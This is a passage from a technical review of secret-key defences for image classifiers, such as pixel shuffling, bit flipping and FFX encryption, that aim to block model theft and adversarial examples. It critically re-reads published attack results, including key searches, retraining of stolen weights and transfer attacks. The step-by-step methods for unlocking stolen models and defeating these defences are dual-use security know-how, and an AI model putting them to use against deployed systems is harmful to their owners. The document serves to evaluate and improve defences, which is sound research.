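Larger blocks make a wrong shuffle more damaging, but they also lower the owner's accuracy under the right key. A value can move up to seven pixels in each direction in an 8 × 8 block but only one in a 2 × 2 block, so even a wrongly shuffled picture stays largely intact with 2 × 2 blocks.

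Small blocks also make lucky guesses more common. With M = 2, a flipping key has only 12 positions, and about one random key in 14 matches the correct key in at least nine of them. With M = 4, fewer than one in 2,000 matches it in the same proportion of positions. Lucky guesses may also explain why the two tests of shuffling with M = 2 disagree so much (25.84% and 36.55%). The 2020 paper does not give the number of wrong keys behind its figure, and with so few positions, an average over a handful of keys could easily be off by that much.

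Someone who steals a model without its key will often get lower accuracy by guessing a key than by submitting plain images. The FFX model with M = 4 classified 37.06% of plain images correctly, twice its average under wrong keys. Bit flipping with M = 4 kept accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing in both cases, so Kiya and colleagues rated it the best of the three methods for access control.

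### Why a wrong key still beats chance

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. A classifier that recognised 22% of the images and guessed the rest would score about 30%. Part of what the LINAC classifier learned under its own key must therefore remain useful under other keys.

In pixel shuffling, every key puts the same values into a block in a different order, so the block's average brightness and contrast are the same under all keys. With M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image keeps an 8 × 8 map of light and dark, which may be enough to tell some ships from some frogs even with the wrong key. Bit flipping destroys this map because it inverts half of the values in a block, which pulls the block's average towards mid-grey whatever the picture shows. Wrong-key accuracy for M = 4 is correspondingly lower, at 12.50% against 20.15% for pixel shuffling. The linear calculation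 showed a similar difference, since averaging a gradient over all shuffles left a blurred version of it, while averaging over all flips gave zero.

LINAC is harder to analyse. Before running the experiment, Rusu and colleagues thought different keys might plausibly produce similar representations of an image. Each set of activations stays at its pixel's position, and the small network has to reproduce the same picture under every key. Edges and flat areas probably leave some trace in the activations whatever the key.

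Nothing in these networks' training rewarded features that survive a change of key. *Adversarial Test on Learnable Image Encryption* (AprilPyone, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2019) reports an experiment in which a network could rely only on such features, because every batch of images got a new random key. The images were encrypted with an earlier block-wise scheme, which splits each eight-bit value into its upper and lower four bits, then inverts some of the results and shuffles them. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 0.506, compared with 0.166 when one key was used for the whole dataset.

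With different keys, the network had an error of 0.506, or an accuracy of 49.4%, on images whose key it had no access to. That is almost five times chance, although AprilPyone and colleagues wrote that "the network did not learn". Under that scheme, a network can therefore correctly classify about half of the test images from features that the key leaves intact. The figure does not apply directly to the later defences, because the scheme is different and the network had extra layers at the front to handle the encryption.

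Features of this kind are promising for an attacker, who can change them without the key. How much they help depends on how heavily the deployed network relies on them. A network trained under a single key can use fine detail that only that key arranges correctly, and the gap between 93% and 30% suggests that the LINAC classifier uses a great deal of it.

### Counting the keys

With M = 4, pixel shuffling has 48! possible keys, equivalent to about 203 bits. Bit flipping, and FFX encryption without its password, each have 3.2 × 10¹³, or about 45 bits. An attacker testing a million keys a second would need about a year to try every flipping key and about 4 × 10⁴⁷ years to try every shuffling key. With M = 2, neither shuffling nor flipping offers much resistance to brute force, since there are 12! ≈ 479 million shuffles and only 924 flipping patterns. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model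 with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) gives somewhat larger key counts for flipping and FFX (2⁴⁸ with M = 4) because its version selects each position independently with probability 1/2 instead of selecting exactly half.

AprilPyone and Kiya remark that the password does not matter in an attack and that the attacker can assume any password. Different passwords encrypt the pixel values differently, so if the remark is right, the trained network must largely ignore the encrypted values, and the key in effect only specifies which half of the positions to read.

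These counts measure security only if the attacker needs exactly the right key and learns nothing from a wrong one. A good cipher meets both conditions, because decrypting with a key that is wrong in a single bit gives output as useless as decrypting with any other wrong key. Keyed classifiers generally meet neither. If a flipping key with at least 40 of its 48 positions right were good enough for an attack, about 117 million keys would qualify, or one in 275,000. An attacker guessing at random would then need about 275,000 tries on average, compared with tens of trillions for the exact key.

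The attacker's search is easier still if accuracy rises a little whenever a key gets slightly closer to the right one, because the attacker can then improve a bad key step by step and test only a tiny fraction of the possible keys. AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledged this in their access-control paper, but left to future work the possibility that a thief might "improve a key by observing the accuracy or the loss".

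### The designers' searches

In the paper that introduced bit flipping and FFX, AprilPyone and Kiya tried three ways of finding a key for their M = 4 models. After each search, they ran PGD with the resulting key and recorded the attack success rate.

| Search | Pixel shuffling (%) | Bit flipping (%) | FFX encryption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, one image | 3.80 | 3.50 | 1.70 |
| Random keys, batch of images | 4.45 | 3.82 | 1.23 |
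| Swap-and-keep | 3.70 | 77.76 | 3.27 |

The one-image search allowed up to 20,000 queries but stopped as soon as the model classified the image correctly. This rule makes the search nearly worthless, because a random shuffling key gives the right answer for about one image in five. The search will often end after a handful of queries with a key that is no better than most, so its low success rate reflects the stopping rule as much as the defence. Judging each key on a batch of images is more sensible, but the attacker still draws keys at random and learns nothing from one draw that helps with the next.

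The swap-and-keep search starts with a random key and measures the model's accuracy on 128 images, which requires the stolen weights. It then tries swapping each of the 1,128 pairs of positions in the key and keeps a swap if accuracy improves. After ten rounds, or 11,280 trial swaps, it returns the resulting key. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. Against bit flipping, the search raised the success rate to 77.76%, although it tried only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 × 10¹³ possible keys.

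The same procedure failed against shuffling, with a success rate no better than that of random guessing. Shuffling is harder because fewer swaps improve the key. A random flipping key is right at about 24 of 48 positions. It typically flips 12 positions wrongly and wrongly leaves another 12 unflipped, so 144 of the 1,128 possible swaps correct two mistakes. A random shuffle is right at only one position on average. Each wrong position has just one swap that would bring in the correct value, so fewer than 50 swaps help, and most of those correct only one position.

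The search may miss even these, because accuracy on 128 images moves in steps of 0.78 percentage points. A swap that puts one value out of 48 in its proper place can make the network slightly more confident in many correct answers without changing any of the 128 predictions, so the search discards it. Using the loss would avoid this, because the loss changes whenever the confidences do. More images and several starting keys would also help. AprilPyone and Kiya had named the loss as a possible guide in their access-control paper, but here they used only accuracy.

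The 3.70% for shuffling shows only that one rather crude search stalled. It would be evidence of security if the search had been strong, or if there were reason to think no search could do better. A successful search, like the one against bit flipping, is evidence of weakness however crude the search was.

### A good key without a successful attack

The 3.27% for FFX is doubtful for a different reason. It depends on both finding a key and computing adversarial examples with it. The attack could fail even with an excellent key, because PGD needs a derivative of the transformation and the cipher has none. The paper does not report how accurate the model was under the keys that the search found.

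A later experiment suggests this may be what happened. In the 2021 access-control study, AprilPyone and Kiya ran a similar search on models of the same type and measured accuracy directly. This version made a single pass through the pairs and also kept swaps that left accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Keys | Right key (%) | Random wrong key (%) | Key found by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, M = 4 | 48! | 92.58 | 20.15 | 25.66 |
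| Bit flipping, M = 4 | 2⁴⁸ | 93.41 | 12.50 | 37.44 |
| FFX encryption, M = 4 | 2⁴⁸ | 92.29 | 18.45 | 80.97 |
| Shuffling after the first convolution | 256! | 94.83 | 10.74 | 20.17 |
| Shuffling after the third group of layers | 1024! | 95.39 | 10.16 | 50.13 |
| Shuffling after the fourth group of layers | 2048! | 95.21 | 11.36 | 89.30 |

FFX was by far the easiest of the three image transformations to unlock, although it had looked the safest in the adversarial test. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments used separately trained models and slightly different searches. Still, a low attack success rate after a key search does not prove that the key stayed hidden.

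The last three models in the table shuffle values inside the network instead of in the image. AprilPyone and Kiya proposed this because a layer inside the network has many more channels than the three colours of an image, which allows more keys at a small block size. The model with the most keys was the least secure. It has 2048! possible keys, a number with almost 5,900 digits, and its accuracy under a random key was barely above chance, but one pass of swaps found a key that gave 89.30% accuracy.

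A likely reason is the position of the shuffle. In a ResNet-18, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the fourth group of layers. The averaging makes many shuffles equivalent, and each value contributes to the output more or less independently, so every correct swap should improve accuracy slightly. After the first convolution, a long chain of nonlinear layers mixes the values, and one correct swap among many wrong ones may not help noticeably. The security of these models depends on how accuracy changes as a key approaches the right one, which neither the number of keys nor the accuracy under a random key measures.

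LINAC's key has only 64 bits, but a swap-and-keep search cannot gradually approach it, because neighbouring integers produce unrelated sequences of random numbers and no wrong seed is nearly correct. An attacker with the classifier's weights does not have to find the seed, though. Rusu and colleagues got better results by training a substitute for the whole transformation.

### Weights without the secret

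MaungMaung and Kiya point out that a key search cannot guarantee the correct key, because the thief does not know how accurate the model should be. But a thief who wants a working classifier only needs a key that is good enough, or can change the weights instead. The 2020 shuffling model with M = 2 reached 46.45% accuracy after retraining on 1,000 labelled images with a forged key. In the 2021 study, a model of the same kind reached 78.01% after retraining on the same number of images.

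Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, openly examines the same weakness in a newer access-control method. At chosen layers, SpanKey adds a key vector to the network's internal activations, or multiplies them by a factor computed from the vector, rather than scrambling the images. For each use, the owner draws a fresh vector as a random combination of the rows of a secret matrix B. A vector is a valid key if it lies in the span of those rows and a wrong key otherwise.

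Yan found that a wrong key may barely reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with multiplicative keys reached 90.4% with valid keys and 90.1% with wrong ones. With additive keys, the figures were 84.4% and 31.7%. Yan calls the failure of the multiplicative keys "key absorption". Training only under correct keys does not penalize the network for becoming insensitive to the key, and later layers can learn to cancel its effect. AprilPyone and Kiya's models also train only under the correct key, so their low accuracy under wrong keys is a by-product that the training procedure does not guarantee. To fix this, Yan trained the network to put images with wrong keys into an extra "reject" class, which reduced accuracy under wrong keys to zero while valid keys still gave 90.3%.

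Measured by wrong-key accuracy, that is perfect protection. Yan then tested a small convolutional network of this kind, trained on MNIST digits, against a thief who has the weights but does not know B, the strength of the keys or the layers that receive them. Without any key, the stolen network rejected 99.2% of the images. But the thief could cut the reject class out of the last layer and retrain the network on 50 labelled digits, about five per class. Ten passes over those 50 images restored accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch on the same images. Retraining only the last layer worked equally well, so the features the owner had trained were still usable without the key.

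Yan concedes that SpanKey's security "depends entirely on the secrecy of B", and that even a secret B does not help once a thief has the weights and a little labelled data. If B leaks, any random combination of its rows unlocks the model. Yan does not claim cryptographic security, and recommends limiting queries and changing the key regularly.

The retraining test used only MNIST, which is easy to learn, and retraining on fifty photographs would probably work less well. Yan did not test adversarial examples, but a thief who has retrained a stolen network has a working classifier with usable gradients, built largely from the target's weights, and can attack it as a surrogate for the target.

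## The designers' tests: gradient attacks run with a wrong key

Retraining takes labelled images and some work. A thief could instead leave the stolen network unchanged, make up a key, and run PGD through both. The designers of block-wise keyed defences mainly tested this attack. The first keyed defence permuted the whole image, and its designers used a slightly different test.

### Permuted digits and clothes

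In 2018, Taran and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each set with FGSM and with three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW). PGD looks for the most damaging change within a limit, whereas CW looks for the smallest change that alters the class. The three versions measure the size of the change by the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm, or the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm). The FGSM and CW tests used different network designs, so the error rates without an attack differ slightly.

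| Test | MNIST, plain (% error) | MNIST, permuted (% error) | Fashion-MNIST, plain (% error) | Fashion-MNIST, permuted (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, CW networks | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 11.50 |
| CW, L2 | 100.00 | 8.64 | 100.00 | 12.12 |
| CW, L0 | 100.00 | 14.53 | 100.00 | 13.48 |
| CW, L-infinity | 99.99 | 12.24 | 99.90 | 12.55 |
| No attack, FGSM networks | 1.00 | 1.40 | 8.60 | 11.20 |
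| FGSM | 92.10 | 18.00 | 60.60 | 27.50 |

FGSM is the crudest of these attacks and did the least damage to the plain networks, but it did the most damage to the permuted ones. This is probably because FGSM always takes its full step, while CW stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary of the network it is run on. A change that barely fools one network will often fail on another. CW can be set to require a wider margin, but the paper does not give the value used.

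Taran and colleagues also describe the design of the networks used to generate the adversarial examples, but not whether those networks were trained on plain or permuted images. If the images were plain, as seems likely, this was a transfer test. It did not include a second network trained on plain images as a baseline, so it cannot show how much of the fall from 100% to 8.64% is due to the permutation.

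The permutation lowers accuracy on photographs too much to be useful. When AprilPyone and Kiya re-tested it in 2020, a model trained with it had an accuracy of 65.16% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.63% under PGD. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, accuracy was only 9.99%, compared with 73.70% for a plain model, and they left the permutation out of their ImageNet comparison.

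### Guessed keys on photographs

AprilPyone and Kiya first attacked block-wise shuffling in May 2020. Their attacker shuffled the test image with a random key, ran PGD on the shuffled image, and unshuffled the result with the same key. With M = 4, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.55% to 89.66% under ε = 8/255, and to 61.60% under ε = 32/255. They called the attack "BPDA-like", although BPDA proper would require the right key. Ordinary PGD, without the shuffling, did slightly better at ε = 8/255, lowering accuracy to as little as 89.17%.

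At the larger limit, accuracy was 84.72% after twenty steps of ordinary PGD from the original image, but 66.45% after twenty steps from a random point within the limit. A random start adds noise to the image, so noise of that size may account for much of the drop. The paper reports no run with noise alone, which would have shown whether gradients taken under a wrong key lower accuracy any further.

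Later that year, AprilPyone and Kiya tested all three block-wise transformations, again with the attacker using their own key. They ran PGD for 50 steps of 2/255 from a random start, with ε = 8/255. They counted successes over 1,000 images that the keyed model had classified correctly. AprilPyone's thesis, Maung Maung (2022), *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, adds PGD results for an attacker who ignores the defence. The thesis reports the same clean accuracies as the earlier paper, so the models are probably the same.

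| Transformation | M | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD success, guessed key (%) | PGD success, defence ignored (%) | CW success, guessed key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.45 | 100.00 | – | 100.00 |
| Pixel shuffling | 2 | 94.45 | 9.80 | 7.90 | 0.00 |
| Pixel shuffling | 4 | 91.84 | 3.30 | 3.82 | 0.00 |
| Pixel shuffling | 8 | 85.12 | 4.00 | 3.19 | 0.09 |
| Pixel shuffling | 16 | 76.22 | 3.42 | 2.21 | 0.00 |
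| Bit flipping | 2 | 95.32 | 9.62 | 8.93 | 0.00 |
| Bit flipping | 4 | 93.41 | 4.64 | 3.18 | 0.00 |
| Bit flipping | 8 | 91.54 | 84.34 | 90.30 | 2.26 |
| Bit flipping | 16 | 92.68 | 98.98 | 98.88 | 5.40 |
| FFX encryption | 2 | 93.67 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 0.47 |
| FFX encryption | 4 | 92.30 | 1.96 | 4.37 | 0.28 |
| FFX encryption | 8 | 91.99 | 1.41 | 4.07 | 0.00 |
| FFX encryption | 16 | 91.38 | 1.60 | 2.17 | 0.28 |

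AprilPyone and Kiya lead with FFX at M = 4, which kept 91.48% accuracy under PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, down from 92.30%. On ImageNet, where they tested only M = 4, the FFX model's accuracy fell from 72.18% to 71.43%. PGD's success rates on ImageNet were 5.69% against shuffling, 6.56% against flipping and 3.77% against FFX.

Knowing about the defence hardly helped the attacker. For shuffling and flipping, the two PGD columns are close, and with 1,000 images a rate near 3% can move by half a point through chance alone. Against FFX, the attacker who ignored the defence did better at every block size, succeeding on ImageNet in 8.86% of cases, compared with 3.77% for the attacker who accounted for it. On CIFAR-10, this attacker reduces the accuracy of FFX with M = 4 to 88.73%, so 91.48% was not the worst case even among simple attacks. Ignoring the defence probably worked better because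 the cipher has no derivative, and an attacker who leaves it out at least has a gradient to follow.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, treat this pattern as a red flag, because an attack designed for a particular defence should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores it. They found a similar pattern in the tests of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each image with random others before classifying it. Its designers measured 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the blending and about 57% against their adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient computation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. With a keyed model, the pattern may also arise because an attacker who knows the method but not the key has very little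 information for adapting the attack.

AprilPyone and Kiya also compared their 91.48% with 46.44% for a model trained with a fast form of adversarial training. The attacker had the correct gradients for the adversarially trained model but only wrong-key gradients for the keyed one, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

### Why CW almost never succeeded

The CW column is the weakest evidence in the table, although it looks like the strongest. Under a random wrong key, a shuffling model with M = 4 misclassifies about four images in five before any attack. CW looks for the smallest change that causes an error in the attacker's copy, and those images need no change. It can therefore return the original image, which the deployed system classifies correctly.

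Even when the attacker's copy of the model works, CW as configured here stops just past the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues note that such examples are typically not robust to noise, and a change of key disturbs them much more than a little noise does. Against the bit-flipping model with M = 16, CW overturned 5.40% of the correct answers, while PGD, using the same kind of guessed key, overturned 98.98%. A CW success rate near zero is therefore not evidence that the other models are robust. The same applies to EAD, a relative of CW that tends to change few pixels. It succeeded in at most 0.19% of cases against every keyed CIFAR-10 model except the two large-block flipping ones, where it reached 3.11% and 8.75%.

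### The models that failed

AprilPyone and Kiya describe the flipping models with M = 8 and M = 16 as broken, although both have far more possible keys than the M = 4 model, which resisted the attacks. There are about 2⁷⁶³ flipping patterns with M = 16, compared with 2⁴⁵ with M = 4, yet attacks on the M = 16 model succeeded almost every time, whether they used a guessed key or no key.

The designers do not explain the failure beyond remarking that block size matters. One possible explanation is that training favours features that work whichever values are flipped, and an attacker can find those features with any key. A convolutional filter slides across the image with fixed weights while the flipping pattern repeats from block to block, so the filter can line up with the pattern in 16 ways when M = 4 and in 256 when M = 16. It is hard to tune one small filter to so many alignments. If this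 explanation is right, these two models should also classify fairly well under a wrong key. But the same argument ought to apply to shuffling with M = 16, where PGD succeeded in only 3.42% of cases, so it cannot fully explain the failure.

Whatever the cause, these two results are the most informative in the table. A model may be vulnerable even if an attack with the wrong key fails, but it is certainly vulnerable if the attack succeeds, because an attacker with the right key can do at least as much.

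### The adaptive tests

AprilPyone and Kiya also designed attacks they called adaptive. In the inverse transformation attack, the attacker estimates the key with the swap-and-keep search, transforms the image with that key, adds noise with PGD, and reverses the transformation to get an image to submit. The attack succeeded in 3.87% of cases for shuffling and 78.22% for bit flipping, both with M = 4. They describe both rates as very low, which is plainly wrong for the 78.22% in their own table.

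For shuffling and flipping, the inverse transformation attack is the same as PGD run through the estimated key. Both operations preserve the size of every change, so the attacker can add the noise before or after transforming the image with the same effect. The earlier test with estimated keys gave 3.70% and 77.76%, close to the results here. The inverse transformation results therefore should not count as separate evidence.

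The designers found no valid adversarial examples for FFX this way, because reversing the encryption left clearly visible distortions, and they reported no success rate. The distortions arise because a change of 8/255 in the encrypted image can shift a three-digit code by about 31, and pixel values occupy only 256 of the 1,000 possible codes. Most shifted codes therefore decode to an unrelated value or to none. Because the attack does not suit the cipher, its failure is weak evidence of how sensitive the network is.

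The EOT attack, which summed gradients over 30 keys, succeeded in 1.70% of cases for shuffling, 1.58% for flipping and 5.24% for FFX. For shuffling and flipping, these rates are lower than with a single guessed key (3.30% and 4.64%). EOT suits a network that works tolerably under every transformation the attacker samples. A keyed network works under one key and badly under most others, so most of the summed gradients come from a network that is classifying badly.

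### Earlier defences that looked strong

Earlier defences that process the image first had done well in their designers' tests and later failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients: their design left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The gradient could be missing or incorrect, vary at random, or vanish or explode in a very deep computation. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

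One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. At ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so it has no useful derivative. Under its designers' attack, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to about 8/255. Athalye and his co-authors replaced each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to zero.

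Another defence randomly resizes each picture and pads it with a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on the ImageNet pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

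A third defence compressed images, cropped them, or rebuilt them from patches of clean pictures, a method called quilting. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest versions, and attributed this to the attacker having no access to the random choices the defence makes when it runs. Combining BPDA and EOT reduced that accuracy to zero as well. But *Obfuscated Gradients* adds, in a footnote based on correspondence with the designers, that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process, a possibility that keyed defences rely on.

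By 2020, nearly all designers were running their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences, most of them tested in this way, and circumvented every one. ME-Net, for example, drops many pixels at random and estimates their values. An attack like its designers' own, which used BPDA but ignored the randomness, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random patterns of dropped pixels reduced it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained network without the preprocessing and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. This showed that the network itself had gained a little robustness, separate from the effect of the preprocessing.

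AprilPyone and Kiya knew this history and argued that their defence was different. They said attackers could approximate the earlier transformations because the transformed image resembled the original, whereas a shuffled or encrypted image does not. The resemblance did help attackers against image compression and similar steps. But a thermometer code looks nothing like a colour value, and the attack on it worked because the attackers knew exactly how the encoding was built. Attackers without the key lack that knowledge of a keyed defence, which is a better reason to treat it differently. The earlier breaks therefore do not prove that keyed models must fall, since those attackers knew everything about the transformation except, in some cases, the random choices. In all these cases, the designers mistook an attack's failure to find adversarial examples for a sign that few exist.

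*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) makes the same distinction and says that telling the two situations apart is nontrivial. The usual test is to run attacks with and without gradients. If those without gradients do better, the gradients are probably unreliable. This is one of five warning signs in *Obfuscated Gradients*, and it appears in the FFX results. On CIFAR-10, two attacks that used only the model's outputs beat PGD at all four block sizes. For M = 16, they reached 6.30% and 6.62%, compared with 1.60% for PGD. However, those attackers also queried the model under a key of their own, so the comparison shows that PGD works poorly against the cipher even in the attacker's copy, but not how vulnerable the system is under the right key.

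Another warning sign, a success rate that stops rising as ε grows, is absent. On ImageNet, PGD's success rate against shuffling rose from 5.69% at 8/255 to about 28% at 32/255. This is only mildly reassuring, because large changes to an image damage most classifiers even when the attacker doesn't know how to direct them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, also object to treating the five signs as a sufficient test, because the signs miss some cases of obfuscated gradients.

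### Information and robustness

The results are encouraging for an owner worried that a thief will take the weights and guess a key. With M = 4 and ε = 8/255, PGD caused the model to misclassify fewer than 5% of the images it had classified correctly on CIFAR-10, and fewer than 10% on ImageNet, whether the attacker guessed a key or ignored the defence. Maung Maung calls this an information advantage and concedes that it does not extend to attackers who work from the system's outputs.

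The concession matters because *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that a compelling threat model should at least allow queries, but the attacker in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests never sees an output computed with the right key. Maung Maung also argues that BPDA cannot apply because the transformed images stay hidden. That is true of the original BPDA, but researchers later broke pixel shuffling by training a substitute for the hidden transformation.

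None of these tests measures how sensitive the deployed network is, because a gradient computed with a guessed key usually points in the wrong direction, however large the system's own gradient is. Neither of AprilPyone and Kiya's papers reports running PGD with the correct key, which would have shown whether the attacks failed because the network has low sensitivity or because the attacker lacked the key. Tramèr and colleagues ran a similar test when they attacked ME-Net's network on its own.

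The designers' key search comes closest to testing an attacker who has the key. Against bit flipping with M = 4, PGD succeeded in 4.64% of cases with a guessed key and in 77.76% with the key that the search found. The transformation, block size and ε were the same in both tests, so at least three-quarters of this model's measured protection came from the attacker's ignorance of the key. For shuffling and FFX, the search did not lead to a successful attack, so the designers' figures don't show how well either would resist someone who has the key.

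## Transfer experiments between models trained under different keys

The designers' 2020 papers do not report an attack with the correct key, but *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022) does. In that experiment, the attacker had the key to a network trained on shuffled images with M = 4. At ε = 8/255, a gradient-based attack (APGD-ce) and a gradient-free one (Square) each changed every correct answer to a wrong one. The shuffled network therefore had no robustness of its own at this limit, and any protection had to come from the attacker not knowing the key. The paper's other results show how much not knowing the key reduces the success of transferred attacks.

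### Plain and keyed sources

Tanaka and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels to suit a vision transformer that they also tested. They trained one ResNet-18 on plain images and others on images transformed by pixel shuffling, bit flipping or FFX encryption, with M = 4, 8 and 16. The attacker knows everything about the source model, including any key, but does not know the target's key and never queries the target.

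They ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately, each under ε = 8/255: APGD-ce, Square, and versions of APGD and FAB (APGD-t and FAB-t) that steer the image towards particular wrong classes. To compute the attack success rate (ASR), Tanaka and colleagues took the images that both source and target classify correctly and counted the share that the target gets wrong after the attack. These are the rates for APGD-ce:

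| Target (ResNet-18) | ASR from a plain source (%) | ASR from a shuffled source, M = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Plain | – | 9.70 |
| Pixel shuffling, M = 4, another key | 99.29 | 25.84 |
| Pixel shuffling, M = 8 | 95.76 | 13.61 |
| Pixel shuffling, M = 16 | 56.04 | 6.58 |
| Bit flipping, M = 4 | 99.22 | 8.37 |
| Bit flipping, M = 16 | 88.08 | 4.17 |
| FFX encryption, M = 4 | 81.81 | 4.44 |
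| FFX encryption, M = 16 | 24.37 | 3.68 |

The right-hand column shows the defender's best case, in which the attacker follows the published method, makes up a key and trains a shuffled surrogate. This attack overturns about a quarter of the correct answers of a model with the same block size, and fewer if the target uses another transformation. In the left-hand column, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier, which requires no key, no stolen weights and no knowledge that the target scrambles its images. This attack overturns 99.29% of the correct answers of the shuffled model with M = 4, leaving it with 2.71% accuracy.

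Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless concluded that keyed models are "effective for making the transferability of AEs [adversarial examples] weak". Their results for small blocks contradict this. The test lacks the ideal baseline, a second plain ResNet-18 trained from a fresh random start, but it includes plain networks of other designs. The same attack succeeded in 97.08% of cases against a plain ResNet-50 and in 54.39% against VGG16, an older convolutional network. Shuffling or flipping with M = 4 thus protected the owner slightly less than switching to a ResNet-50 with no key. The defence clearly succeeded only with FFX at M = 16, and even there a plain vision transformer was not far behind, with the attack succeeding in 32.16% of cases.

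APGD-t transferred less often than APGD-ce but showed the same imbalance. With M = 4, APGD-t examples made on the plain model overturned 78.16% of the shuffled model's correct answers, while those made on the shuffled model overturned 15.28% for a model with another key and 6.73% for the plain model. FAB-t transferred at rates of at most 2.51% between different ResNet-18 models. It has the same weakness as CW, and anyone who tested keyed models only with such attacks would wrongly conclude that the key stops transfer.

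### Why transfer is so uneven

Gradient alignment alone cannot explain the imbalance, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. But under an L-infinity limit, the attacker uses only the signs of the source model's gradient, and attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other.

In a hypothetical example with four neighbouring pixels, a plain network's score has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), so only their overall brightness matters. The keyed system responds to brightness in the same way, but also to a fine pattern that depends on its key, (3, −3, 3, −3), so its gradient with respect to the original image is (4, −2, 4, −2). An attacker working from the plain network lowers all four pixels by ε, which reduces the keyed system's score by (4 − 2 + 4 − 2)ε = 4ε. An attacker working from the keyed system lowers the first and third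 pixels by ε and raises the other two by ε, which reduces the keyed system's score by 12ε but leaves the plain network's score unchanged.

If this is what happens in real networks, the keyed surrogate is a poor source because an attack made on it exploits details that matter only under its own key. The plain surrogate has no such details, so an attack made on it targets the features that both networks use. The results for Square, which uses no gradients, fit this account. The imbalance nearly disappears, with 15.17% from the plain source to the shuffled model with M = 4 and 11.66% in the opposite direction.

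Transfer can be uneven for reasons other than a key. In the same study, APGD-ce attacks between two plain models succeeded in 32.16% of cases from ResNet-18 to the vision transformer and in 9.60% in the other direction. The transformer and the shuffled network were about equally poor sources of attacks on a plain ResNet-18.

The example is too simple to explain the measured rate of 25.84% between two shuffling keys. If the other key's pattern were (3, 3, −3, −3), the attack would do nothing to that model either. Networks trained under different shuffles must share some weaknesses that a plain network has to a lesser degree.

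In *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples*, Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of four vision transformers, each trained under its own shuffling key with M = 16, again on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. APGD-ce attacks succeeded in 2.24% of cases when the attacker had one of the four keys, and in 97.25% when the attacker had two. The first figure suggests that an attack on one keyed transformer has little effect on the other three. The second is harder to interpret, because the two attacked models supply half of the average, and their wrong predictions, if confident enough, can outweigh two correct ones without any transfer.

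*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) cites Tanaka and colleagues for the claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly between keyed vision transformers. But the only keyed networks in the preprint by Tanaka and colleagues are ResNet-18s, so its tables cannot support that claim.

### What enlarging the pictures does

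Resizing an image from 32 to 224 pixels enlarges it by a factor of seven. A block with M = 4 is then four-sevenths as wide as one original pixel, so the shuffle disturbs very little real detail.

Tanaka and colleagues do not say how they filled in the new pixels. The simplest method turns each original pixel into a 7 × 7 patch of one colour, and about a third of the 4 × 4 blocks then fall entirely within one patch. If the patch is orange, with red 200, green 120 and blue 40, such a block contains sixteen copies of each number. The shuffle spreads these 48 values over the positions and colour channels in a fixed order, which mixes up the colours and adds a speckled texture but leaves the average at 120 under every key. The remaining blocks straddle two or four patches, so shuffling them also mixes a few neighbouring pixels. A smoother enlargement method gives blocks of nearly equal values,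 with much the same result.

The shuffle therefore preserves almost all the brightness information in the enlarged image. With M = 4, the enlarged image has 56 × 56 blocks, more than the 32 × 32 pixels of the original. At the original size, the same M leaves only an 8 × 8 map. With the enlarged image, a plain surrogate can learn nearly everything about brightness that the keyed network could use, whatever the key.

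Clean accuracy fits this explanation. Tanaka and colleagues do not report it, but FAB-t changes very few answers, so accuracy under that attack is a close substitute. It was about 92% for shuffling with M = 16, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya measured 76.22% on clean pictures at the original size. A block with M = 16 on the enlarged pictures spans only 2.3 original pixels in each direction. The owner would need M = 28 to disturb as much of the picture as M = 4 does at the original size, but the largest value tested was 16. The transfer rate had already fallen from 99.29% to 95.76% and then to 56.04% as the blocks grew to that size.

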